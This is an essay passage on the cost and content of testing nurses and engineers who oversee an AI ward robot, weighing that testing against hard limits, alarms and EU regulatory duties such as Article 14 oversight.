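Testing takes time that a hospital could spend on patients. At 30 seconds a question, 40 questions would take 20 minutes, or about ten hours for the 31 staff in the ward study, not counting feedback or second attempts. Preparing the situations would take much longer, but a manufacturer could do most of that once for all its customers. European lawmakers softened the duty on AI literacy partly because of a similar concern, the burden on small companies. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the risk, and by the same principle, staff overseeing a robot that only delivers linen would need to answer only a few questions.

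The test should check whether a nurse knows that the robot can't detect someone behind the bed, not whether she knows how its depth camera works. An engineer who can explain the camera but doesn't know about this blind spot should fail. Some knowledge of the mechanism, such as the rule about the missing path, is still worth teaching because it helps in situations that no test has covered.

The most serious objection is that alarms and hard limits protect people better than understanding does. A robot that can't move faster than walking pace won't hit a patient at high speed, even if the nurse misunderstands how it works. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design first, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. Under the regulation, a robot that learns must not act outside its defined task and area, and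 an emergency stop may only back up other safeguards. Experts interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also said that human oversight can't address every risk.

If a hard limit can prevent a harm, the hospital should use the limit and leave that harm out of the test. But the ward robot's worst failure is missing a fall, and no limit on its movement would prevent that. An alarm would help only if a second system, such as a pressure mat, could detect what the robot had missed. For the patients most likely to fall, buying the mat may well be better than training the nurse.

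Someone also has to choose the limits and alarms and check that they are enough. A computer can prove that a robot will obey a specification, but a person still has to decide whether obeying it would keep patients safe. Siu and colleagues' participants did a similar task, and they would have done better by approving everything. A hospital that relies on hard limits should therefore test the people who approve them, including engineers who are confident in their own judgment.
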